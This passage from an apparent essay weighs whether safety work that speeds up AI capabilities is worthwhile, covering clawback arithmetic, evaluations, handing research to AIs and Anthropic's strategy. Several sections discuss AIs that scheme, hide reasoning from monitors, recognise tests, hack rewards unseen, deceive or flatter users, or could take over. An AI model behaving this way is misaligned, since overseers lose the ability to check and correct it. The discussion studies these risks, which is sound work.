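Conjecture broadly agreed, though it put the turning point nearer GPT-2. Both sides therefore thought further acceleration in 2023 was probably harmful and disagreed mostly about how harmful. Conjecture was also less confident that visible progress produces a good response. It pointed out that greater awareness of AI risk had arguably led some people to push capabilities harder.

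Christiano thought there was a fair chance he would later change his mind in the other direction. He might conclude that good safety work didn't really start until researchers had systems in which they could study the risks. If so, faster progress in 2023 would have been beneficial.

The record since then gives this some support. Yan and Hewitt's experiments on models that hack their rewards without mentioning it in their reasoning would have been hard to do in 2020, as would the tests showing that OpenAI's Astra was less monitorable than earlier models. Researchers learned about these problems by studying models that had them, which is good evidence that r is above 1 for at least some technical work. But we can't infer much from this about whether the speed-up that made those models available earlier has been, or ever will be, partly returned.

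### Research that takes years in sequence

Soares argues in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) that better models may help little with research that has to happen in sequence. He criticizes researchers who justify a capability side effect by saying that their work advances alignment more than capabilities.

He imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that can be done in parallel, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, no matter how many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A project that brings AGI two years closer is then fatal, even if it completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

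For research like this, a late year is worth as much as an early one, so r equals 1. The net effect of a one-year speed-up is then c − 1, which is a loss unless the clawback is complete.

Soares compares the slow part of alignment to Einstein's development of general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. Such work can take one person years to rebuild the basic concepts. Sometimes a new generation has to grow up with flawed concepts before anyone sees how to replace them. He thinks a field that needs three rounds of this can't finish in five years, no matter how important it has become. He expected only a few years between the first rudimentary AGI and the end.

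He has also observed that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many of them don't finish in a quarter of the time. Talented newcomers tend to start their own research programs instead of contributing to existing ones. This fits his argument, but it may equally be because the field is young and its members haven't agreed on a method.

Christiano disputed Soares's claim that alignment research is mostly sequential while capability research is mostly parallel, and said Soares had offered no real evidence for it. One commenter noted that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering speeds up a great deal when more people work on it, as it does in wartime. The reply was that engineers can divide up a problem only after someone has worked out what to build, and that alignment hasn't reached that stage. Another commenter thought a complete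 theory might not be necessary, because practical methods that work on today's systems could make those systems safe enough to help align the next ones.

It is unclear how far AI itself could shorten the slow part. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Two teams that make the same discovery contribute no more than one would. A million copies of an AI researcher could therefore do very little to speed up work on a problem that has to be solved one step at a time.

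But an AI researcher might also take each step faster. Suppose people have completed 15 years of one of Soares's 25-year pieces when an AI arrives that thinks ten times as fast. If the remaining work is all thinking, the last 10 years of it take one year, and r is 10 even for sequential research. If the work involves slow experiments, or people need time to understand and check the new concepts, r will be much closer to 1. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that automation is important because making superintelligence safe may take an enormous amount of work in a short time. He also insists that how much time there is still matters when AIs do the work.

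Soares favors some theoretical research on the nature of intelligent agents, even though it might advance capabilities, because he thinks it makes progress on the sequential part of the problem, the people who do it are less likely to publish dangerous results, and most of the AI field isn't looking for ideas there. He warns that if unusual research does shorten timelines, it is more likely to shorten them a lot, because nobody else was about to discover the same thing. On his account, a project's side effect is easier to justify if its safety result would otherwise have taken many years.

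Another participant thought the most important quantity was the time between understanding the basic shape of AGI and reaching strong superintelligence. He guessed that each doubling of this period could be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. Keeping the systems people use close to the limit of what is technically possible might help lengthen it. A critic asked why capability research by safety-minded people wouldn't bring both ends of the period forward. If it did, the clawback would be zero, and the period would arrive earlier without getting longer.

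### If the valuable time is now

By mid-2026, leading developers were saying that dangerous AI might be close. In a June 4 blog post, Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to design its own successors with little human help. It wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that alignment research could keep up (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). The following month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

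If these warnings are right, 2026 is part of the valuable later period that Christiano had in mind in 2023, and the argument that once justified some acceleration now counts against it. Suppose a month in 2026 is worth two months in 2023. With a clawback of 0.5, a one-month speed-up in 2023 would have broken even (0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0). If the clawback has since fallen to 0.2, and the few remaining months will be worth no more than the present one, the same speed-up now has a net effect of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 months, or −1.6 months at 2023 values. Christiano had already noted that current progress could be significantly net negative if catastrophically risky AI was very close.

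Time in 2028 may be even more valuable than time now, but a speed-up today helps only if it makes progress slower later, before the danger arrives. A short remaining period leaves little time for that slowdown. If dangerous AI is still a decade away, Christiano's original argument applies much as it did in 2023.

A safety team that is unsure which situation it is in should give extra weight to the first, where danger is near, because each month matters more if few are left. Suppose the team thinks the two situations are equally likely. If danger is near, a one-month speed-up loses 1.6 months at 2023 values, as above. If danger is far off, a month now is worth the same as in 2023. With a clawback of 0.5 and later time worth three times as much, the speed-up then gains 0.5 months. The average is a loss of 0.55 months.

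The belief that time is worth more later also leads some people to oppose pausing AI now, since a later pause would give researchers better systems to work with. Katja Grace disputes this in *AI pause* (2026), arguing that nobody can stop AI development at exactly the right moment, so progress would continue into the dangerous range while governments and companies tried to stop. She adds that an early pause would make a later one easier, because people would have built the machinery for pausing and seen that it was possible.

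Commenters offered the COVID-19 pandemic as a counterexample, since the first round of restrictions may have left the public less willing to accept another. One gave about a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one more likely. Another said that the usual reason for waiting is that a company can pause only as long as its lead over competitors lasts. *Slowing AI* makes the same exception, arguing that buying time now mostly doesn't reduce the time that can be bought later, but that a company can use up its lead only once.

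Carlsmith is more hopeful about the late period. He thinks a large coalition of countries could probably hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling computing power, and that these would be the most valuable years for alignment research. He also thinks political will could grow dramatically as AI transforms the world. But the commercial temptation to continue will grow too, and better algorithms will let smaller and harder-to-find groups catch up. Preparing for a pause therefore makes sense given how valuable late time is, but that value is a poor reason to give up months now in the hope of getting them back.

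### Does measuring AI bring the response forward?

If people respond to dangerous AI only when they can see it, measuring what AI can do might prompt them to respond before more capable systems arrive. Policymakers would understand some of what they need to know two years earlier than they otherwise would.

This was the main argument of Christiano's July 2023 post on language-model agents. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals (now METR), an evaluation group he had helped start. He wanted the group to publish its tests and results, detailed descriptions of what agents did well and badly, and even small improvements in agent design that it couldn't separate from the results.

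Christiano expected a better understanding of AI capabilities to help in three ways. Companies would be less likely to underestimate their models and so spend too little on security and other precautions. Governments would have the evidence of dangerous capabilities that they need before they act. Careful developers would be less likely to fail because of a mistaken belief, such as that their AI can't tell a test from the real world. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

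Publication also has a capability side effect. People who learn that models are better than they thought may invest more, and a clear account of what models can't do shows engineers what to fix. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the acceleration.

He gave several reasons for thinking the harm was small. The people pushing AI forward already knew what models could do, so published results mostly informed outsiders. Enthusiasts were already investing so heavily that a little more enthusiasm would add less than before, whereas policymakers were sensitive to clear evidence. Recent progress had come mainly from making models larger and more efficient, which didn't depend on knowing their weaknesses in detail. He also expected some of the lost time to be recovered later.

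The argument about outsiders is the most convincing. It applies better to test results than to the tests themselves, which developers can use to improve their models. No calculation supports the ratio of 5 to 10, and Christiano said that an increase in understanding is hard to measure.

### Cotra's survey

Christiano accepted that a small group shouldn't take a risky step if most informed people think it does harm. He believed most AI safety researchers supported sharing this kind of information, and a few weeks later Ajeya Cotra checked whether they did.

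At the time, Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. She wanted to pay researchers to build better tests of what language-model agents could do in the real world, and to study their effects more broadly. She expected this to shorten timelines but thought the benefits were greater. She first asked 47 people whether the funding would be net positive or net negative, ignoring other uses of the money.

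She chose relatively senior people who had worked full-time on existential risk from AI for several years. She tried to cover the main sectors and schools of thought, including academics, company employees, policy researchers and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works. She also looked for people with well-developed opinions of their own. Thirty of the 47 replied:

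| Overall view | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Twenty-five of the 30 were positive or leaned positive, and one leaned against. Their first instincts were more mixed, with 16 favorable and 11 torn. Most said they weren't deferring to others, and 25 rated the independence of their views at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favor. A more serious limitation is that Cotra picked the respondents and told them her own view in the invitation. She was also married to Christiano, which she disclosed, and she made ARC Evals ineligible for the money. The survey is good evidence that she wasn't acting against the opinion of her field, but much weaker evidence that the field was right, since the respondents were guessing about the same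 unmeasured effects as Christiano.

Soares was one of the four who had no idea. He agreed that people need to know what AI can do, but feared that the tests would miss the real problems and create a false sense of security. He thought even accurate tests might not help, because he knew of no workable plan for responding if they revealed danger. He would have preferred effort to go into hard limits on the capabilities of current kinds of AI.

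Habryka leaned positive, but said his answer depended on the project. A $5 million project to train advanced language models on many game environments seemed bad to him, but he thought smaller projects that adapted existing models for less than $1 million were probably good. Jonathan Uesato was positive overall, and even more confident about tests of specifically dangerous capabilities, because they are more clearly connected to safety and do less to advance AI in general.

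### What the measurements did

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for the tests in November 2023. The British and American governments' AI safety institutes soon used two of the resulting tests, LAB-Bench for biology research and Cybench for hacking, to examine Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

Companies also began making safety commitments that depend on measurement. Under an if-then commitment, a developer agrees that if its model reaches a certain level of capability, it will take a certain precaution, such as pausing training until it has better safeguards. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. People who disagree about how fast AI will progress can still agree on an if-then commitment, but it works only if someone can tell when a model has reached the specified level.

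By early 2025 Coefficient Giving was worried that the available tests weren't good enough to identify dangerous AI capabilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat people in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. Cybench tested skills that could build toward catastrophic hacking but didn't directly test the most dangerous ones, such as finding valuable unknown flaws in software. Tests could help rule out a danger when a model scored low, but a high score often wasn't enough to show that the danger was real. Outside evaluators also had trouble getting enough access to the models.

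Measurements have since become part of the case for slowing down. Dawn's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control* (2026) reports that when Anthropic called for a coordinated pause in June 2026, it cited evidence that AI's ability to complete tasks on its own was doubling about every four months. Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss also relies on a measurement. Christiano hoped for this kind of response, although nobody can say how much later it would have come without the published tests.

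Soares's doubt has held up too. OpenAI released Astra despite its poor monitorability results. Bostrom's model shows why this matters. In a version with safety tests, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so a system with a 95% chance of causing catastrophe almost always fails, while one with a 20% chance passes four times out of five. Even tests this crude are useful because a developer can launch sooner after good results and wait after bad ones, but they are no use if the results don't affect when the developer launches.

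The effect on development is harder to trace. SWE-bench Verified began as part of OpenAI's safety work and became a standard metric for new models. Coefficient Giving's second call for proposals, for harder tests, could have a similar effect. Coefficient Giving preferred tasks that give detailed scores instead of a pass or fail, offer the model feedback along the way, and run on widely used software. These features make a test more informative, but developers also want them in reinforcement learning tasks. One of the abilities Coefficient Giving most wanted to measure was AI research, where a better training task could speed up progress the most.

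Evaluators can reduce this downside by choosing what to publish. Coefficient Giving asked for representative private test sets, which developers can't train on. In the discussion of Christiano's post, one commenter worried that companies would compete for the best score on a test of dangerous abilities, and suggested publishing only the highest score that any model achieved on each task. ARC Evals was already doing something similar by reporting how many agents had completed each task. Governments can still learn what AI can do from results like these, and companies have less to boast about.

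## Does it help to speed up the abilities that safety research needs?

If AI systems will do much of the future safety research, the abilities they lack will limit that research. In 2026, several safety researchers proposed developing those abilities early, before AI gains abilities that mainly make it more dangerous. This is deliberate capability work, so Conjecture's higher standard of evidence applies to it. Its defenders think improving these capabilities would itself lower risk.

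### Handing over to weaker models

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny give a detailed version of the proposal in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. They imagine a developer that is in a hurry, perhaps because a reckless rival is close behind, and can't supervise all the work it needs from its AIs. The developer eventually lets the AIs do nearly everything, including aligning their successors, handling risks from other AI projects and making strategic decisions. Greenblatt and Stastny think this would be very risky and would much prefer to have more time.

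The AIs would have to be able to automate AI research, which companies are already working toward. They would also have to work through confusing questions with no agreed method for answering them, foresee safety problems, and make sound strategic decisions with little feedback. Researchers often call this conceptual reasoning, which people use when no experiment or proof can settle a question. Greenblatt and Stastny don't think the AIs' conceptual reasoning has to be superhuman. They name four people with very different views of AI risk, including Nate Soares and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, and guess that judgment as good as any of theirs would probably be enough.

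They want to hand over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires. They expect weaker AIs to be less likely to scheme, that is, to pretend to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Weaker AIs are also easier to supervise before the handover, and a thief could do less damage with them. But one missing ability can spoil this plan. If AIs are good at everything except strategy, the developer has to keep training more capable ones until their strategy is good enough, and by then the AIs may be much better at hiding their reasoning.

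A more capable AI would also work faster, but Greenblatt and Stastny doubt that this matters much, because people would need at least a few months to prepare a safe handover anyway. If the AIs then have to do work that would take people a year, they need 18 days at 20 times human speed and less than a day at 500 times, so the faster AI saves about two and a half weeks. If the work would take people 25 years, the faster AI saves more than a year, and the argument for weaker AIs depends on running many copies of them at once.

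Greenblatt and Stastny want to avoid bringing dangerous capabilities closer, but they acknowledge that with their proposal "some general acceleration might be unavoidable". They therefore favor improving narrow abilities, such as skill in philosophy, over making AIs more useful in general. The latter would clearly speed up AI progress, and they think it is seldom worth doing. They also worry that any AI able to take over safety research might already be extremely superhuman in other ways, in which case the weaker and safer AI they hope to use would never exist.

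### How much is a head start worth?

Suppose a project lets AI automate safety research *a* months sooner but also brings dangerous AI *b* months closer. Safety researchers then get *a* − *b* extra months of automated research, while everyone loses *b* months overall. If automation adds *v* ordinary months of safety research to each month, then

net gain = v(a − b) − b

For a project that brings automated safety research forward by four months:

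| Dangerous AI arrives sooner by | Extra months of automated safety research | v needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 4 | 0 |
| 1 month | 3 | 0.33 |
| 2 months | 2 | 1 |
| 3 months | 1 | 3 |
| 4 months | 0 | No value is enough |

If AIs add ten times as much useful safety research as people do, v is 10, and even a project that brings dangerous AI three months closer is worthwhile. The proposal therefore appeals to people who expect AIs to do nearly all of the important work. For someone who thinks the outcome depends mainly on politics, v is close to zero, so the project loses time for very little benefit.

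Which kind of research AI automates first also matters, because it affects the alignment tax. Suppose a developer stays safe as long as it does one unit of safety research for every four units of capability research. Without AI, safety takes 20% of its effort. If AI makes capability research 10 times as productive but safety research only twice as productive, safety takes 56%. If safety research also becomes 10 times as productive, the share falls back to 20%. But if a new ability doubles the productivity of both, from 10 to 20 and from 2 to 4, the share stays at 56% and the developer reaches dangerous capabilities sooner.

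The amount of extra work needed to make AI safe will probably vary with how capable the AI is. AIs about as capable as people have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe on their own, so the first ones may need relatively little safety work. By the time strong superintelligence arrives, researchers may know how to build minds that are safe by design. The need for safety work should therefore be greatest in between, for mildly or moderately superhuman systems. That is also when AI is most likely to have automated capability research much better than safety research, because capability researchers have clear scores to improve, whereas recognizing a safer approach can take philosophical judgment. Faster automation of safety research, and AI tools that help companies or countries agree to do this much safety work, would help most if they came before this peak.

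Safety research may get faster feedback than capability research once AIs do well on tasks that take hours but fail on tasks that take months. Capability researchers will then have to wait a long time for each result, while many safety researchers can still learn from tasks that take minutes. If so, safety automation may fall less far behind than the peak argument assumes, and there is less reason to accelerate it deliberately.

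A developer can also speed up safety research by giving it more computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking the extra safety compute from customers leaves the dates of capability advances unchanged and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if AI is much more dangerous to begin with. These figures depend on how Gan calibrated the model, but they show that a company can speed up safety research without making its AIs smarter. Gan also finds that committing the compute early, before anyone knows which safety methods will work, has little downside unless the safety work also advances capability.

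### Could AI help arrange a pause?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, wants AIs to be better strategists for a different reason. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, he suggests that a strategically competent AI might realize that nobody yet knows how to safely carry out recursive self-improvement, in which AIs design ever more capable successors. It might then persuade people to pause and help them do so.

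Dai's earlier plan was to make AIs better at philosophy, so that they could help align the next generation of AIs and guide people through the transition. He now fears this is too hard. Like philosophy, strategy gives little feedback, but its goal is clearer, and developers can build up to it from simpler strategic tasks that are easier to train AIs on.

Dai prefers this plan to one in which AIs refuse to do capability research, because companies would treat a refusal as a fault and train it away. A commenter worried that companies could also train away an AI's honest assessment of the risks. If repeated training biased AIs against seeing the danger, better strategic skill would not produce the advice that Dai hopes for.

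Another commenter objected that plenty of people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they lack the power to coordinate everyone else, and good advice does not give them that power. Impartial advice could still help if all sides trusted it, but rivals would need a way to check that an AI adviser wasn't biased toward the company that built it. AI companies would also have the most capable models and the most computing power to run them, so AI lobbying might well strengthen their side of the debate about a pause.

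The plan also depends on near-human AIs already being aligned. Dai warns that misaligned ones could use their strategic skill to take over. In *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them*, frmsaul (2026) gives a reason why such AIs might not want a pause. People may care about so many things that a future missing one of them would seem terrible, while an AI might be content with a much wider range of futures. It could then accept a successor whose values differed somewhat from its own, even though people could not. This is a strong objection to the hope that self-interest will make AIs stop, but a weaker one to Dai's plan, since an aligned AI would judge its successors by what people want.

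Several commenters expected strategic skill to improve with general capability, whether or not safety researchers work on it. If they are right, a special effort to improve it would make it arrive only slightly sooner, and might also speed up general capability.

### The same abilities speed up capability research

Critics of the whole approach think that the abilities AIs lack for safety research are mostly the same ones they lack for capability research. Today's AIs often hold poorly founded beliefs, struggle with messy conceptual questions, and are unreliable on tasks where nobody knows the right answer. This makes them worse at safety research, but also at judging which new training methods are promising and working out why an experiment failed. Fixing these weaknesses would probably speed up AI progress in general.

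Some of the abilities that safety research needs are much less useful for capabilities research than others. Knowing how to weigh competing moral theories does little for someone designing a faster training run, whereas knowing which evidence to trust helps with almost everything. The critics accept that philosophy is probably a safer target for training than reasoning about questions with no known answer. But they doubt that anyone can train a model in philosophy without also training that kind of reasoning, because a model that learns to think through philosophical problems may learn a more general way of handling confusion. Even if the model improved only at philosophy, another developer might use the same technique to improve research skills.

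The critics also think trustworthiness will be scarcer than skill. Before a developer hands safety research over to AIs, it needs AIs that are good at the research and will honestly try to do it well. Current models sometimes flatter their users, deceive them or ignore their developers' guidelines, and nobody can reliably prevent this. Larger models and companies' own efforts to train research judgment may supply the skill anyway. If so, working directly on alignment would help with a handover at least as much as speeding up research skill would, and it would also help people whose plans don't involve a handover.

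Greenblatt and Stastny partly agree. They say a large part of the difficulty is avoiding AIs that scheme, a problem they mostly assume someone else has solved. They also point out that it is often hard to tell whether an AI did bad work because it lacked the ability or because it didn't properly apply the ability it had. Better alignment can fix the second problem and so make the AI more useful, as RLHF did. So the critics' alternative also has capability side effects, though probably smaller ones than a deliberate attempt to improve reasoning.

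### Better reasoning could make AI scheme

williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, makes a more troubling objection. Current AIs are already somewhat misaligned, on this view, but they are too poor at conceptual reasoning to turn scattered bad tendencies into a consistent plan. An AI that reasoned better about its own goals might notice that they conflict with its developers' goals, and start to hide this. Improving conceptual reasoning would then bring scheming AIs closer relative to other capabilities, and leave people less time to get useful safety work out of AIs that don't scheme.

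The proposal's defenders call this "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines", in a passage that williawa quotes, but they expect better conceptual reasoning to speed up safety research more than it speeds up scheming. Scheming also takes other skills, such as reasoning without writing anything down, controlling what appears in the chain of thought, and recognizing tests. If a smaller model can do the conceptual work that safety research requires, the developer can stop at that model, which is worse at all of these skills than a larger one would be.

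That argument works only if the developer stops there. Suppose better training gives a medium-sized model good enough strategic judgment, which would otherwise have required a large model. A developer that trains only until its AI is ready for the handover can use the medium-sized model and spend the saved time checking it, which lowers risk. A developer that trains until a fixed date will build the large model anyway. That model will be better at strategy than it would have been and just as good at hiding its reasoning, so the improvement may raise risk.

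Speeding up these abilities may also raise risk if no handover ever happens. People would then still check the AIs' work, so progress would depend mostly on how fast they could check it, and better conceptual reasoning would add less to safety research. A safety team that wants to improve these abilities therefore needs reason to believe the leading company will change its plans in response. The company's published commitments would be relevant evidence, but it might not keep them in a close race.

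### Work that AI can't hurry

Some ways of reducing risk depend on calendar time. People who want governments to pause AI have to build support for it. Engineers are still developing verification technology, which would let countries check whether others are using AI chips as agreed. New alignment projects have to raise money and hire people. An AI with better conceptual reasoning might help a little with each, but it can't bring elections forward or quickly persuade a suspicious government. If speeding up safety research also brings dangerous AI closer, these efforts lose time and get little help in return.

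How much it helps to speed up these abilities depends on whether automated research can make the risks manageable quickly. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that after a good handover, the AIs would have perhaps a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of only about a month. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even allowing for companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI. The United States' lead over China is far shorter, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

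The two estimates are about somewhat different things. A month at 30 times human speed amounts to two and a half years of continuous thought, and the 90% estimate applies only if the developer has already built AIs that it can trust. Even a 10% chance of failure is much larger than what Lifland means by "very small". But someone who agrees with Lifland should be reluctant to give up even a few months of diplomacy for better automated research.

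Greenblatt and Stastny hope the AIs themselves could gain more time after the handover, by negotiating with foreign rivals or arguing for new policies. This could make up for some of the loss, but it would come late and would depend on governments being willing to act on the advice of AIs that a private company controls.

### Have companies already taken every easy gain?

Some defenders play down the effect on AI progress. AI companies are spending so many billions on better agents, they argue, that a small safety team is unlikely to find anything useful that the companies have missed. The critics reply that three claims do not fit together:

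- Safety researchers can readily improve conceptual reasoning, because companies neglect it.
- Conceptual reasoning also helps with capability research.
- Companies have already found every easy way to advance capabilities.

If companies have not overlooked any easy ways to advance capabilities, a safety team will either find it hard to make progress or produce results that do not help capability research.

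The logic is sound, but it leaves room for a more modest position. Companies have good reasons to neglect conceptual reasoning even if it would help them somewhat. Customers can't easily tell which AI gives better advice about a ten-year strategy, good training data is scarce, and nobody can grade the answers automatically the way DeepSeek graded math problems. A safety team might therefore improve conceptual reasoning a great deal and AI research a little, so *b* in the earlier formula would be small but not zero. A defender can reasonably hold this view but has to estimate *b*, and can't dismiss it on the grounds that companies are already trying hard.

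In a related argument, Conjecture said in 2023 that markets become efficient only when well-informed people work to make them so, and that this hasn't happened in every part of machine learning. The slow spread of chain of thought may be an example. A technique that the leading companies already know could still help developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, because those developers tend to be further behind.

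### Can anyone raise these abilities separately?

The evidence so far gives the critics some support. Researchers have found that training models on logic puzzles can produce new reasoning skills and raise scores on math tests that weren't part of the training. Chain of thought also helps with many kinds of problems. But logic and mathematics are closely related and both have definite answers, so transfer between them is weak evidence that training in philosophy would make a model better at designing AI systems.

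Mathematics may be a better place to look for safety gains with few side effects. AI has become very good at it without any special effort from safety researchers, and some approaches to alignment rely heavily on proofs. In May 2026 one advocate of this approach knew of almost nobody building the tools to turn more than $100 million of computing power into mathematics useful for safety. Such tools might also help capability researchers prove things, but they would mostly use an ability that models already have and wouldn't require a smarter model.

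A direct test of the main proposal would compare two copies of the same model, one given extra training in conceptual reasoning and the other an equal amount of ordinary training. Experts who didn't know which copy was which would judge their work on difficult safety questions. Researchers would also test both copies for scheming and for skill at choosing AI experiments. The proposal would look much stronger if the first copy did clearly better work on safety but was no better at choosing AI experiments and no more likely to scheme. One critic has said that successful examples of such narrow improvement would change their mind, as long as the method couldn't easily be used to improve other abilities.

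If the first copy improved about as much at choosing experiments as it did on the safety questions, the critics would be right about shared bottlenecks. If it schemed more, williawa's objection would be more serious, and it would apply even if timelines hadn't changed. Finding no increase in scheming would be harder to interpret, because a model that reasons better may also be better at recognizing when it is being tested.

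## Does it help to keep safety-focused developers at the frontier?

Capability gains also affect which companies lead. If one frontier developer takes the risks of AI much more seriously than its rivals, a safety technique that improves its products could lower risk by keeping that developer competitive, even if the technique doesn't change how anyone designs AI. Anthropic's founders relied on this kind of argument, so most of the evidence comes from that company's record.

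### What a place at the frontier is for

One reason to keep safety-focused developers at the frontier is that it gives them access to the strongest models. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods, such as debate, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how each method changes as models grow. Anthropic expected that only large models could provide convincing evidence that large models are dangerous, if they are. It admitted a difficult trade-off, because safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

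Another reason is influence. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for the whole industry. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says this works far better for a company at the frontier. Finally, a company that is ahead can stop for a few months to fix a problem without falling behind.

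A company in close second place can do most research, but only one with a clear lead can pause without a rival overtaking it.

Access to frontier models is the weakest reason to build them, because outsiders can sometimes study them too. For example, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's Astra. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a September 2026 passage in which Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The disadvantage of such access is that it depends on the company's consent.

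Christiano also doubted that developers should scale up faster in order to study safety problems sooner. He thought that most of the apparent value came from being first to do the easy research on a new model, and that this research would be just as easy if the model arrived later.

### The safety budget

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives a formal argument for helping careful developers. It considers a "rushed reasonable developer", one that shares the reader's worries about AI but can't slow down much, perhaps because a dangerous competitor is a year behind. This developer adopts the precautions that reduce risk most relative to what it gives up for them, and stops when the next one isn't worth the sacrifice.

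Let R be the developer's resources and x the part it spends on safety. It chooses x to maximize

V(R − x) + W(x)

where V is the value of capability progress and W is the value of safety. At the best choice, another unit is worth equally much in either use. Now suppose R grows. If capability progress has diminishing returns, the extra unit of progress is worth less than before, so the developer moves some of its new resources to safety. The safety budget grows although the developer cares no more about safety than it did.

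In an invented example, a careful company has 110 researchers. It needs 100 of them on capabilities to keep level with a reckless rival, which leaves 10 for safety, and dangerous AI is 24 months away. Progress beyond the rival's is worth nothing to the company, an extreme case of diminishing returns. It then discovers a technique that makes its capability researchers 20% more productive. The result depends on how much the rival learns:

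| Rival's gain in productivity | Researchers needed to keep level | Researchers left for safety | Months until dangerous AI | Researcher-years of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technique exists | 100 | 10 | 24 | 20 |
| 0% | 83 | 27 | 24 | 53 |
| 10% | 92 | 18 | 22 | 33 |
| 20% | 100 | 10 | 20 | 17 |

If the rival learns nothing, the company does more than twice as much safety work and no one loses time. If the rival gets the full gain, the company does less safety work than it would have without the technique, and safety researchers everywhere else lose four months. The outcome is just as bad if the company keeps the technique secret but uses it to go faster.

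A temporary advantage can still help. If the rival copies the technique after six months, the company completes about 26 researcher-years of safety work instead of 20, but dangerous AI arrives three months sooner. Whether that is net beneficial depends on how much safety work happens outside the company.

Redwood Research makes the same qualification about its own argument, noting that the effect is weaker than one would naively expect because advances spread between companies through products, new hires, conversations at parties and hacking. A capability side effect lowers risk in this way only if it helps the careful developer more than its rivals, the advantage lasts long enough to make up for the lost time, and the developer uses the advantage for safety.

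### Can published research favor careful companies?

Publishing a technique makes it available to everyone, so most published safety research fails the test. RLHF did, because OpenAI's competitors soon used it in their own chatbots.

One promising exception is research that reduces the computing power needed for a precaution only careful companies take. Suppose a company uses 10% of its computing power to monitor its AI agents, and a published method cuts this to 2%. The company frees 8% of its computing power for other work, while a rival that never monitored its agents gains nothing. If the reduction persuades the rival to start monitoring, the careful company loses some of its relative advantage, but the rival becomes safer.

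A safety team inside a company can also publish the safety result and keep the capability gain private. In 2023 Anthropic said it generally didn't publish capability research, because it didn't want to speed up progress, but it did publish alignment work. Separating the two is hard when a single algorithm produces both effects. Anthropic puts RLHF in a category it calls "alignment capabilities", between capability research and the study of whether models are aligned, and says such techniques are often economically valuable.

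Secrecy also makes a company harder to check. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Such redaction makes sense for a company that wants to preserve its lead, but it leaves governments and rival companies less able to learn from the evidence or judge the conclusions for themselves.

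Some advocates of openness believe that rivals already know roughly what a leading developer is doing, in which case secrecy preserves little of its lead. Skeptics reply that even a few internal results can show rivals which research direction works. One suggestion is that information should ideally flow from reckless companies to careful ones and not the other way, which would mean asking the most careful companies to publish the least.

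### Anthropic's changing promises

Anthropic gave up a lead in 2022. That spring it trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Christiano later called this a reasonable model of good behavior, because Anthropic held Claude back despite believing that a public demonstration would help it raise money. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began deploying Claude once its lead over the best public models had shrunk. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the chatbot boom by some months, but it also let OpenAI decide how the boom began.

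In 2023 an Anthropic employee reportedly said that the company wanted to stay near the frontier to keep its research relevant, but not to lead, because that would intensify the race. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most of the usual benchmarks. Some people in the safety community felt that Anthropic had broken an understanding, because conversations with its staff had led them to think it would not advance the frontier. Others replied that it had never publicly promised this.

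The public record supports the second group on the narrow question. *Core views on AI safety* promised to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities but contained no rule about staying behind competitors. The dispute still matters for the argument about safety budgets, because people who supported Anthropic expecting restraint were relying on something nobody could enforce.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was supposed to be firmer. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A comprehensive rewrite in February 2026 removed that commitment. Jared Kaplan told Time, as quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

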